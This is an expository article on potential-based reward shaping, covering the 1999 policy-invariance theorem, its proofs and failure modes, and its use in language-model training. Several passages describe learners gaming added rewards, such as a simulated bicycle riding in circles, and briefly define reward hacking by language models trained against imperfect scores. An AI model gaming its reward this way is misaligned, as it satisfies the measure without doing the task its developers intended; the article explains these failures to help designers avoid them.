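# Reward Shaping with Intermediate Criteria, from the 1999 Theorem to Language-Model Training

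## What is reward shaping, and why was it needed?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds extra rewards to those that define the task, so that the learner gets feedback before it reaches the goal as well as when it does. Robot researchers began using the technique in the early 1990s and took its name from animal training. They also found that a learner can collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which added rewards leave the best behaviour in any task unchanged. The same question now arises with language models, because developers add rewards for single steps of reasoning, for milestones, and for meeting the items of a rubric (a list of written criteria).

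### The basic terms, in one corridor

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, uses a small task that can illustrate all the vocabulary. Four squares are arranged in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a goal just beyond square 4. A learner can move left or right, except on square 1, where it can only move right. It loses 1 point for each move, except the move into the goal, which earns 100 points and ends the attempt.

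The *state* is the square the learner stands on, the *action* is the move it makes, and the *reward* is the number that follows, here −1 or 100. A *policy* is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that the learner uses to choose its next action, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin on every square." The *return* is the total reward of one attempt. A learner that starts on square 1 and always goes right loses 1 point three times and then gains 100, for a return of 97. Many tasks also have a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the 100 points received on the fourth move are worth only 72.9 at the start. Klassen's corridor has no discounting (γ = 1), so delay lowers the return only through the −1 for each move. A task of this form is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens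 next depends only on the present state and action, not on the route that led there.

Three further quantities measure how good a position or a move is. The *value function* V(s) gives the return a learner can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Under "always go right" the four squares have values 97, 98, 99 and 100. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the learner takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

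A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

On square 3, moving right has a Q of −1 + 100 = 99. This equals the square's value, so the move's advantage is 0. If the learner moves left, it loses 1 point and lands on a square worth 98, so the move's Q is −1 + 98 = 97. Its advantage is −2 because the learner loses 1 point on the step left and another on the step needed to undo it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

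### Why late reward makes slow learning

Without the penalty for moving, every reward before the goal is zero. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. This does little harm in the corridor, where a learner that starts on square 1 and chooses each move by coin toss needs 16 moves on average to reach the goal. But that average grows with the square of the distance. In a corridor of 100 squares it is 10,000 moves, and until the learner reaches the goal, nothing in its experience distinguishes a good move from a bad one.

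The first success does not settle matters either. A standard learner keeps an estimate of Q for every square and move, starts them all at zero, and after each move corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. On the first successful attempt, the bracket is zero for every move but the last, because each earlier move earned nothing and led to a square whose estimate was still zero. Only the last square before the goal gains a useful estimate. Each further success extends the useful estimates roughly one square back along the corridor. A learner that rarely succeeds therefore learns slowly, because it needs many successes and waits a long time for each one.

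The underlying problem is *credit assignment*, which means working out which actions in a long attempt were responsible for its result. If a learner wanders for 40 moves before reaching the goal, some of those moves helped and many had to be undone, but the single reward at the end is the same for all of them.

### From lever-pressing to bicycles

Animal trainers had met this difficulty long before. A rat that gets food only for pressing a lever may take a very long time to press one by accident, so the psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded any movement towards the lever. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues trace the idea at least to his work of 1938. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a paper on shaping in captive animals, attributes the word "shaping" to his later article "How to Teach Animals".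 When Skinner taught a pigeon to peck a spot, he first fed it for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. Computer versions of the method tend to omit this gradual raising of the standard, and the added reward often follows a fixed rule throughout training. Under a fixed rule that rewarded every turn towards the spot, the pigeon could have kept getting food by turning away and back, without ever pecking the spot.

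In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) applied the idea to simulated and real robots. According to *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of their later book, a separate piece of code called the reinforcement program continually rewarded and punished a small mobile robot as it acted. One kind of robot had to chase lights but run for shelter at a loud noise. Training went faster when the experimenters taught one module to follow lights, another to flee noise, and a third to choose between them. The hard part was often training the third, because rewards for local decisions had to add up to correct behaviour overall. Shalizi writes that it would be nicer to reward only the overall behaviour, but that credit assignment is probably the most intractable obstacle to doing so.

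In the same years Maja Mataric was training groups of robots to gather pucks and bring them home. Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, rewarded several goals separately and added functions she called progress estimators, which immediately reward a robot for measurable progress towards a particular goal and penalise it for losing ground. She expected them to make learning less sensitive to occasional errors and to reduce the rewards a robot got by luck, when an unsuitable action happened to end well. She tested the estimators on four foraging robots, against the same multiple rewards without estimators and against a standard learner that received a reward only when a robot dropped a puck at home.

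The best-known failure in the field came from leaving out that penalty. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, as they recount in a passage Klassen quotes, they rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest of the lap, so every lap produced a net reward.

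In the corridor example, with the penalty of 1 point a move restored and a bonus of 3 points added for each move to the right between squares, a step right earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each round trip between neighbouring squares therefore gains the learner 1 point. The direct run from square 1 to the goal earns 106 points, but a learner that shuttles back and forth passes that total on its 107th round trip. With no discounting, the longer it puts off the goal, the higher its return.

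Discounting alone does not remove the trap. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a simplified version of the bicycle problem on a 20 by 20 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners and γ at 0.99. They gave the learner a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, toward the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the learner with the bonus got worse with practice because it discovered a loop that earned more reward than reaching the goal.

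The learning itself worked in each of these cases. The learner found behaviour with a high return under the rewards it was given, but those rewards no longer matched the task. More training or a better algorithm would only have made the learner circle more reliably.

### Language models as learners of the same kind

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language-model training, describes this as a decision process. The start state is the prompt, each later state adds the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model receives a score when the response is complete.

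The natural unit of action is larger for an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a web browser over many exchanges. Each action is everything the model writes in one turn, and the next state depends on what the tool or web page returns. *Stratagem* (2026), a paper on training models through games, uses the turn as its unit on the grounds that a meaningful piece of reasoning spans many tokens. The state is also harder to define than a square in a corridor, because the agent may not see everything in its environment that affects the result.

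These attempts are long. By Zhang's figures, a response to a school-level arithmetic problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward is usually a single number given at the end of the attempt.

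An *outcome reward* is a number given once, for the final result. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run tests on the code. These checks are easy to run and hard to dispute, but a near miss gets the same reward as nonsense, and a correct answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning behind it is poor.

Many tasks people give a language model have no reference answer to check against, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the prompt, the response and grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. It can assess work that no program could, such as an essay or a single step in an agent's work. Its score is still a proxy, and Zhang argues that researchers should not treat such scores as measures of a step's contribution until they have calibrated them against what happens when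 the model continues from that step or takes a different one.

Training against an imperfect score can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. One common restraint is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It lowers the reward as the model moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training began. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older form of the penalty, which subtracts from each token's reward β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference. With β at 0.04, the coefficient used in the paper's own training, doubling a token's probability relative to the reference lowers its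 reward by about 0.03. The penalty is meant to change the objective, so the best policy under it is a compromise between scoring highly and staying close to the reference.

The same paper introduced *group-relative training*, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Its predecessor, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), needed a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate the value function. Shao and colleagues dispensed with it. For each question they sampled a group of 64 responses, scored them all, and compared each score with the group's average:

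advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two responses in a group of eight are correct, each token in the correct responses gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token in the others gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong responses less probable.

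Both of the old difficulties return in this scheme. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, as will about 53% of groups of 64. In such a group every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the outcome reward has no effect on the model. When a group does contain a success, credit assignment is still crude. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on agent training, points out that the standard method applies one advantage to every turn and token of an attempt. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and dozens of sound ones afterwards, the method penalises them all equally.

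Researchers have responded with *process rewards*, given for intermediate steps of reasoning or action, and with many methods for dividing the final reward more finely. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes one such method for agents, lists reward shaping of the 1999 kind among the established ways of handling delayed reward. Zhang divides the 69 papers in the survey into two groups. In 56 of them, the method changes how a signal derived from the outcome is divided among the actions. Reward shaping belongs with the other 13, because it supplies an additional signal, like the one Randløv and Alstrøm gave their bicycle, without estimating which actions were responsible for the result.

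## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

The bonus of 3 points for each step right failed in the corridor because the learner could lose 1 point by stepping left, then step right and earn the bonus again. A natural fix is to subtract 3 points for each step left. Ng and colleagues proved that a general version of this fix is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policy in every task.

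To make the repair general, the designer gives each state a number, its *potential*, Φ. The added reward for each move is then the potential of the state the learner enters minus that of the state it leaves. Klassen gives squares 1 to 4 the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The table compares the rewards for moves between neighbouring squares, with no discounting.

| Reward | Step right | Step left | Round trip |
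|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Task reward plus 3 for each step right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Task reward plus the difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the potentials, a step right still earns 2 points immediately, but the total reward for a round trip is the same as in the original task.

The name comes from physics, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*. In a field such as gravity, the energy needed to move an object depends on where it starts and ends, not on the path it takes. For example, a hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no net height, whatever the route.

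### The theorem and its conditions

The *shaping reward* F(s, a, s′) is the number the designer adds when the learner takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The shaped task has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the original, but its reward is R + F, where R is the task's own reward. F is *potential-based* if some function Φ of the state satisfies, for every s, a and s′,

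F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues do not require Φ to be well chosen. A bad choice can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr (2024) warns in the lecture slides *Shaping*, but it does not change the optimal policy.

The theorem has two halves, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) restate in an appendix to *Robusta*, a paper on machine learning for feature selection:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every optimal policy of the shaped task is also optimal in the original task.
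- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original.

Klassen adds the reverse of the sufficiency half, that every optimal policy of the original task is also optimal in the shaped one. The two tasks therefore have the same optimal policies, which is what *policy invariance* means. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes last updated in March 2025, Porteus established a result similar to the sufficiency half in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

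Tasks without discounting (γ = 1) need extra conditions, because an endless attempt could have an infinite return. Klassen lists two: the task must have an end state that the learner can never leave and in which it earns no more reward, and the learner must reach that state with probability 1 from any state and under any policy. The formula for F then only has to hold for moves that start outside the end state. The simple value formulas below also require the end state's potential to be zero.

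Klassen's corridor doesn't meet the condition about reaching the end, since a learner that always turns back on square 2 never gets there. The conclusion still holds because the differences in potential between squares can add or subtract at most 9 points in total. A learner that moves back and forth forever at −1 a move loses points without limit, so no policy that avoids the goal can become optimal.

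### Proof by cancelling terms along a path

Suppose a learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. It collects three shaping rewards, each discounted for its delay:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Once the brackets are multiplied out, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation works for a path of any length T:

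total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The states in between have dropped out of the sum. In an endless attempt with γ below 1, the last state's term shrinks towards zero because γᵀ does. In an attempt that ends, that term is zero if the designer has set the last state's potential to zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add −Φ(first state) to the return, and the policy has no influence on the first state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the sum is the same on every path the learner might take from that first state.

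In the corridor, a direct run from square 1 earns 2 points on each of its first three moves and then the reward for entering the goal. If the goal has potential 0, the last move earns 100 + 0 − 9 = 91, and the whole run earns 97, as it did without shaping. Klassen's drawing gives the goal a potential of 9, so the last move earns 100 and the run earns 106. The extra 9 points are harmless in the corridor because it has only one ending, so every attempt that arrives gains them.

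Parr notes that people sometimes leave the γ out of the formula for F. With γ at 0.9, a step from square 1 to square 2 should earn 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 added points, and the step back should earn 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. The step back comes one move later, so it is discounted to −2.7 and the two cancel. If a designer leaves out γ and gives 3 points for the step right and −3 for the step left, the learner gains 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 points from the round trip, which repeats the old mistake on a small scale.

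Even with the correct formula, the added rewards around a loop do not always sum to zero when future rewards are discounted. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as a potential. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that waits for one step in a state with potential −10 earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 added point. Waiting does not raise the learner's total, however, but only brings part of it forward. Suppose the goal is one move away and has potential 0. A learner that enters it at once earns 10 added points. A learner that waits first earns 1 point and then 10 points discounted to 9, for the same total of 10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: the discounted sum of added rewards is the same for every policy, so no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

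Jenner and colleagues add a condition for tasks with infinitely many states: Φ must be bounded. For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and two endless roads lead left and right from a starting point. Φ is 0 at the start and all along the left road, and 2, 4, 8 and so on along the right road. The first step right adds 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 point, and every later step right adds 0, since 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0, 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0 and so on. Steps along the left road add nothing. F has the required form, yet a learner gains a point by going right, because the potential doubles with each step and cancels the halving from the discount. Klassen defines a decision process as having finitely many states, so any potential on it is bounded and the problem cannot arise.

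### Proof from the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation expresses the value of an action through the value of the best action that can follow it. If Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return available after action a in state s, then

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the next states s′ that may follow, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Klassen's proof starts by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets it also adds γΦ(s′) and takes it away again:

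Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The last Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same whichever action a′ the learner takes. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are exactly F. If Q̂ stands for Q* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the shaped task's optimal Q-function. In each state s, every action's value has fallen by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. On square 3 of the corridor, where the potential is 6, moving right was worth 99 and moving left 97. With the goal's potential at 0, the two moves are now worth 93 and 91.

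Without discounting, terminal states need separate treatment because their value must be zero in both tasks. To handle this, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) require Φ to be zero in every terminal state in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*.

Lu and colleagues also extend the theorem to several learners at once. In a stochastic game, each player has its own reward, and the next state depends on what all the players do. The counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Lu and colleagues give each player its own potential and subtract it from both sides of the inequality that defines an equilibrium. As with the best action above, the inequality still holds because the potential depends on the state, and no player's choice of action in that state affects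 it. The shaped game and the original game therefore have the same equilibria.

### Every policy shifts by the same amount

The proof by cancellation did not assume that the policy was optimal. It therefore gives a stronger result, which Klassen states as a remark. For any policy π, good or bad,

shaped Vπ(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

shaped Qπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

*Reward Shaping* derives these identities by working backwards from the end of an attempt. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the shift holds for s′, its shifted value contributes −γΦ(s′). The Φ(s′) terms cancel, leaving −Φ(s), so the shift also holds for s. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

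The shift is the same for all policies, so the gap in value between any two of them does not change. For example, a policy that tosses a coin to choose its direction on square 3 and goes right everywhere else will, on average, step back once before getting past that square. Square 3 is therefore worth 97 under this policy, 2 points below the best possible value of 99. In the shaped task it is worth 91, still 2 points below the best possible value, which is now 93.

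The identities imply that a policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in the shaped task as in the original, and that each action's advantage is the same in both. This matters because training usually stops before a learner reaches the optimum. If shaping preserved only the optimal policies, a learner within 2 points of the best shaped return might still be doing badly at the original task.

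What does change is the comparison between one state and another. Under "always go right", the four squares were worth 97, 98, 99 and 100. With Klassen's potentials and a goal potential of 0, they are worth 97, 95, 93 and 91. The values now fall as the learner approaches the goal, although it is getting closer to the 100 points. Nothing has gone wrong, since the learner has already collected part of the reward on the way. But anyone who reads the shaped values as a ranking of positions will get the ranking backwards. (If Φ equals the optimal value function, every optimal value in the shaped task is zero.)

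Jenner and colleagues proved that if an added reward F preserves the optimal policies in every task, it also preserves the ranking of all policies. Their argument uses a task in which the original reward is always zero, so every policy is optimal. Since F preserves the optimal policies in this task too, every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. All policies therefore earn the same expected total from F, and adding F to any other task changes their expected totals by the same amount.

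This suggests a quick check on a proposed shaping reward. If a learner trained on that reward alone would come to prefer some behaviour, the reward can change the best policy in some tasks. Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus for cycling towards the goal fails this check, because a learner with no other reward would ride in circles to collect it. A potential-based reward passes, and it can still help by giving the learner some feedback earlier than the task alone would.

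### Why no other form is safe in every task

According to Parr's statement of the necessity half of the theorem, every shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in at least one task. That task need not be the one the designer is working on.

The 3-point bonus for stepping right would be harmless in some versions of the corridor. If the penalty for each move were 2 points instead of 1, a round trip would lose 1 point overall, and the best policy would again be to go straight to the goal. The bonus would also be harmless in a one-way corridor, where the learner could never earn it twice on the same square. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes this qualification: other changes may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

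To see why a bad task must exist, suppose two routes lead from state A to state B, each two steps long, one through state U and the other through state L. A potential-based reward adds γ²Φ(B) − Φ(A) on both routes. Suppose another shaping reward adds a total of 5 points on the route through U and 3 on the route through L. This reward changes the best policy in a task where the learner chooses its route at A, both routes lead to B with certainty, and everything after B is the same. The task itself gives 1 point, at the moment of choice, for going through L.

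In the original task, the route through L is better by 1 point. In the shaped task, that route earns 3 + 1 = 4 points and the route through U earns 5, so every optimal policy of the shaped task goes through U and is wrong for the original task. If the two routes' total bonuses differ by any amount, the same problem occurs in a task that gives half that amount as the original reward for the route with the smaller bonus.

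It remains to show that every F outside the potential-based form has such a pair of routes somewhere. Jenner and colleagues prove this for endless routes, with γ below 1, by supposing the opposite. If all routes that start in the same state collect the same discounted total of F, that total depends only on the starting state. Define Φ(s) as minus the total from s. A learner that steps from s to s′ and continues collects F(s, a, s′) plus γ times the total from s′, so

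−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging this gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential-based form. Any F without that form must therefore give different totals on at least two routes from the same state.

Two routes between the same states can earn different added rewards even if each is only one step long. Suppose two buttons lead to the same next state, and the designer adds a point for pressing the left one. No function of the state can produce this difference, because both buttons start and end in the same states. If the original task gives half a point for the right button and nothing for the left, the added point makes the left button the better choice, which changes the best policy.

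In a less obvious case, from *Robusta*, Wang and colleagues trained a learner to choose a classifier's features one at a time. Their potential is a score for a classifier trained on the features chosen so far, so the added reward for each choice is the resulting change in the score. They suggest capping large changes if the learner attends to only one part of the score, but advise against it where possible because it may break their guarantee.

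Capping the added reward at each step can change the best policy, because the capped differences in score no longer cancel. In a made-up example, adding feature A first raises the score from 50 to 90, and adding B then changes nothing. Adding B first raises the score to 70, and adding A then brings it to 90. Without a cap, both orders earn 40 points. With a cap of 20 points a step, choosing A first earns 20 and choosing B first earns 40. If the task itself gave a reward of 10 points for choosing A first, a learner trained with the cap would still choose B first.

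### Does partial knowledge of the task help?

According to Jenner and colleagues, the 1999 necessity proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. *Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse for this reason. Designers usually know more. Someone training a robot on a grid knows that it cannot jump from one corner to the other, even without knowing where the walls are or how likely the robot is to slip. Perhaps that knowledge would make other shaping rewards safe.

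Jenner and colleagues showed that, in many cases, ruling out impossible jumps between states gives the designer no extra freedom in choosing added rewards. They replaced the assumption of total ignorance with a weaker one, which they call *distinguishing actions*. It requires that, if a state can lead to either of two next states, at least one version of the task consistent with the designer's knowledge lets the learner choose between them. Under that assumption, and with γ below 1, bounded potential-based rewards are still the only additions that preserve the optimal policies in every version of the task.

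A bonus outside the potential-based form can be harmless if the learner cannot control the event that earns it. Suppose every attempt opens with a coin toss that no action can affect. An extra point for heads raises every policy's expected return by half a point, so the order of the policies stays the same. The corridor example is a different kind of exception, in which the designer knew how much each move reduced the return. Both examples rely on a specific fact about the task, and the bonus may change the best policy if the designer is wrong about that fact.

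### Rescaling the whole reward

The 1999 abstract names one other safe change, familiar from utility theory: multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. If the designer doubles every reward in the corridor, each move loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 200, and the direct run earns 194 instead of 97. Every other policy's return also doubles, so the policies stay in the same order. The multiplication has to cover the whole reward, because doubling only the goal reward changes its size relative to the penalty for each move. Rescaling and shaping can be combined, since a task with reward cR + F, where c is positive and F is potential-based, has the same optimal policies as one with reward R.

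Rescaling a reward is not a special case of the shaping theorem, although the course notes *Inverse RL* describe it as one. Doubling a reward R means adding R to itself, and R is not usually a difference of potentials. In the corridor, for example, R totals −2 over a round trip, whereas an undiscounted difference of potentials would total 0.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in discounted tasks that never end, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the standard safe changes for such tasks. A constant k on every step is the shaping reward for a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state, and it adds k/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. In a task that ends, the constant can change the best policy because longer attempts collect it more often. If the designer adds 2 points to every move in the undiscounted corridor,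 a step between squares earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and the best policy is to move back and forth forever.

Rescaling also explains why *Robusta* can use a shaping reward that gives the end state a nonzero potential. The task has no discounting, and its only reward is the classifier's score on the final set of features. The shaping rewards add up to that score minus the fixed score at the start. The shaped return is therefore twice the original return minus a constant, so the same set of features is best under both.

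## When does the guarantee fail?

After the cancellation in the proof, two terms remain, one for the state where an attempt starts and one for the state where it ends. The starting term is harmless, but the ending term needs more care. Two practices that go beyond the 1999 theorem also need care: changing the potentials during training, and attaching potentials to actions as well as states.

### Attempts that end

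Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the result for an attempt of N moves:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(start state)

The learner's actions affect which state comes last and how many moves it takes to get there, so γᴺΦ(final state) can differ between policies. This term acts as an additional reward for finishing, which the designer may not have intended.

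In Grześ's example, a learner in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the second is worth more when the discount factor γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At a typical discount factor of 0.99, the first is worth 109.9 points and the second 990.

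Grześ had already met this problem in his 2010 doctoral thesis, where he proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move. He later saw that this does not work, because the misleading potentials can come one step earlier. Suppose the learner must pass through a state with potential 1,000 before the bad ending, or one with potential 10 before the good ending. It receives 1,000γ for entering the state before the bad ending, and no later shaping reward cancels this, while the whole route to the good ending earns 10γ + 100γ.

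The remedy that works is to keep the shaping reward on the last move and set the final state's potential to zero. The last move then subtracts the waiting room's potential, so the bad route earns 1,000γ − 1,000γ = 0 and the good route earns 10γ + γ(100 − 10) = 100γ, as in the original task.

Grześ found that without discounting, the guarantee holds if all end states have the same potential, which is why Klassen's goal potential of 9 was harmless in the corridor. With discounting, a shared potential can still distort the task because it is multiplied by γᴺ, which shrinks as the attempt gets longer. A positive potential favours finishing early, and a negative one favours delay.

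Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can give the last move a negative reward. If the state before the goal has a potential of 5 and the goal's reward is 1, the shaped reward for moving into the goal is −4. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this in simulated robot tasks by keeping every potential below 0.9 when the goal's reward is 1, so the shaped reward for reaching the goal is always positive.

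Time limits create end states that are easy to overlook. Many training programs stop an attempt after a fixed number of moves, and Grześ's rule requires the learner's final state to have zero potential. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it. If the corridor task stops after three moves, a learner that starts on square 1 cannot reach the goal, so every policy returns −3. If the squares keep their potentials at the cut-off, a learner that ends on square 4 gets −3 + 9 = 6 and one that ends on square 2 gets 0, so shaping favors square 4 even though the two outcomes are equally good in the shortened task.

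A designer might welcome that preference, since a time limit is often a convenience of training and not part of the real task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, set the potential to zero at true endings but leave it unchanged at the time limit, and they bound the resulting error. With a limit of 324 moves and a γ of 0.99, γᴺ is about 0.04. The leftover term can change the gap between two policies' returns by at most 2γᴺ, or about 0.08, times the size of the largest potential. With a much shorter limit or no discounting, the error could be large enough to matter.

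The same condition applies when several learners share a task. Grześ took a two-player game in which the first player's opening move leads either to a safe 9 points or to a second choice, where the players gain 10 points if they choose alike and lose 10 if they differ. He stopped the game after two moves and gave the losing state a large potential. If that potential is 30 and there is no discounting, players who choose differently end up with 20 points, so neither has a reason to change. The shaping has added a Nash equilibrium to the game.

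In R-max and related algorithms, the potential of the final state can usefully guide exploration. R-max learns a model of the task and plans as if any state it has not tried often enough led to the highest possible return. Its planned paths stop at these unknown states. If their potential is zero, the shaping rewards cancel and don't affect where R-max explores, however informative the potentials are elsewhere. Grześ proved that the designer can give unknown states any potential of zero or more without losing the algorithm's optimism about them. Giving the more promising unknown states higher potentials then steers R-max towards them.

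### Potentials that change during training

A designer who learns more about a task during training may want to revise the potentials, and some programs do so automatically. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee survives if each potential carries a time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the learner arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. The same number is therefore added when the learner enters a state and subtracted when it leaves, even if the designer has revised that state's potential in between. The terms cancel as before, and the return changes only by the start state's potential when the attempt began, provided the final term vanishes.

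One experiment tested whether a learner could still find the best route when its potentials never stopped changing. The learner had to cross a maze whose best route took 41 moves, and every time it entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the potential was between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which on average drew the learner away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 attempts each, learners in both versions still found the 41-move route, though more slowly than learners without shaping. The first version did more harm because its potentials carried no information, whereas moving away from the goal is correct in some parts of the maze. Some researchers had previously believed that a learner could not settle until its potentials stopped changing.

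Papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how widely the result applies. Müller and Kudenko use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge which of two images is closer to the goal. They train a network on these judgements to supply the potential, retrain it throughout, and state that the guarantee still holds. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the 2012 result requires a specific structure and does not cover arbitrary bonuses that change over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against claiming invariance in the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or stored experience.

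Most of the conflict disappears once one checks whether, within an attempt, the program subtracts the same value of Φ that it added. A mismatch can arise with a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves on which the learner trains repeatedly. Suppose square 2 of the corridor had a potential of 3 when the learner stepped there from square 1 and back, and the designer has since raised it to 6. If the program uses the new potential for the move into square 2 but the old one for the move out, the round trip adds (6 − 0) + (0 − 3) = 3 points. The two moves lose 2 points, so the trip gains 1 point overall, the same gain that the naive bonus for stepping right produced.

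Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recomputing every stored reward with the newest network, using it for the potentials at both ends of each move. The round trip then earns (6 − 0) + (0 − 6) = 0. Between updates, their learner trains on an ordinary task with fixed potentials, so the 1999 theorem applies. Each update changes the values to be learned but leaves the optimal policies the same.

Matched potentials cancel along any path, wherever their values come from. But if those values depend on the learner's own history, the reward for a given move is no longer a fixed function of the states and the action. The shaped task is then a Markov decision process only if its states also include the relevant parts of the learner. According to the *Unified Framework* paper, a theorem about that much larger process does not establish invariance in the original one or show that a learner with changing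 targets will converge.

### Advice about actions

People often know what to do more readily than how good a position is. "Push the cart the way the pole is leaning" is advice about an action, and a potential defined on states cannot express it directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the theory in 2003 by giving a potential to each pair of state and action:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

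The sum still cancels, but the leftover term is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the learner's first action. Each action's shaped Q-value is therefore its original value minus its own potential. On square 3 of the corridor, moving right was worth 99 and moving left 97. If an adviser gives the right move a potential of 5 and the left move 0, the shaped values are 94 and 97, and a learner that picks the larger one goes left, even though both the advice and the task favor moving right. The learner must add the potential back when it selects an action, which restores the values to 99 and 97.

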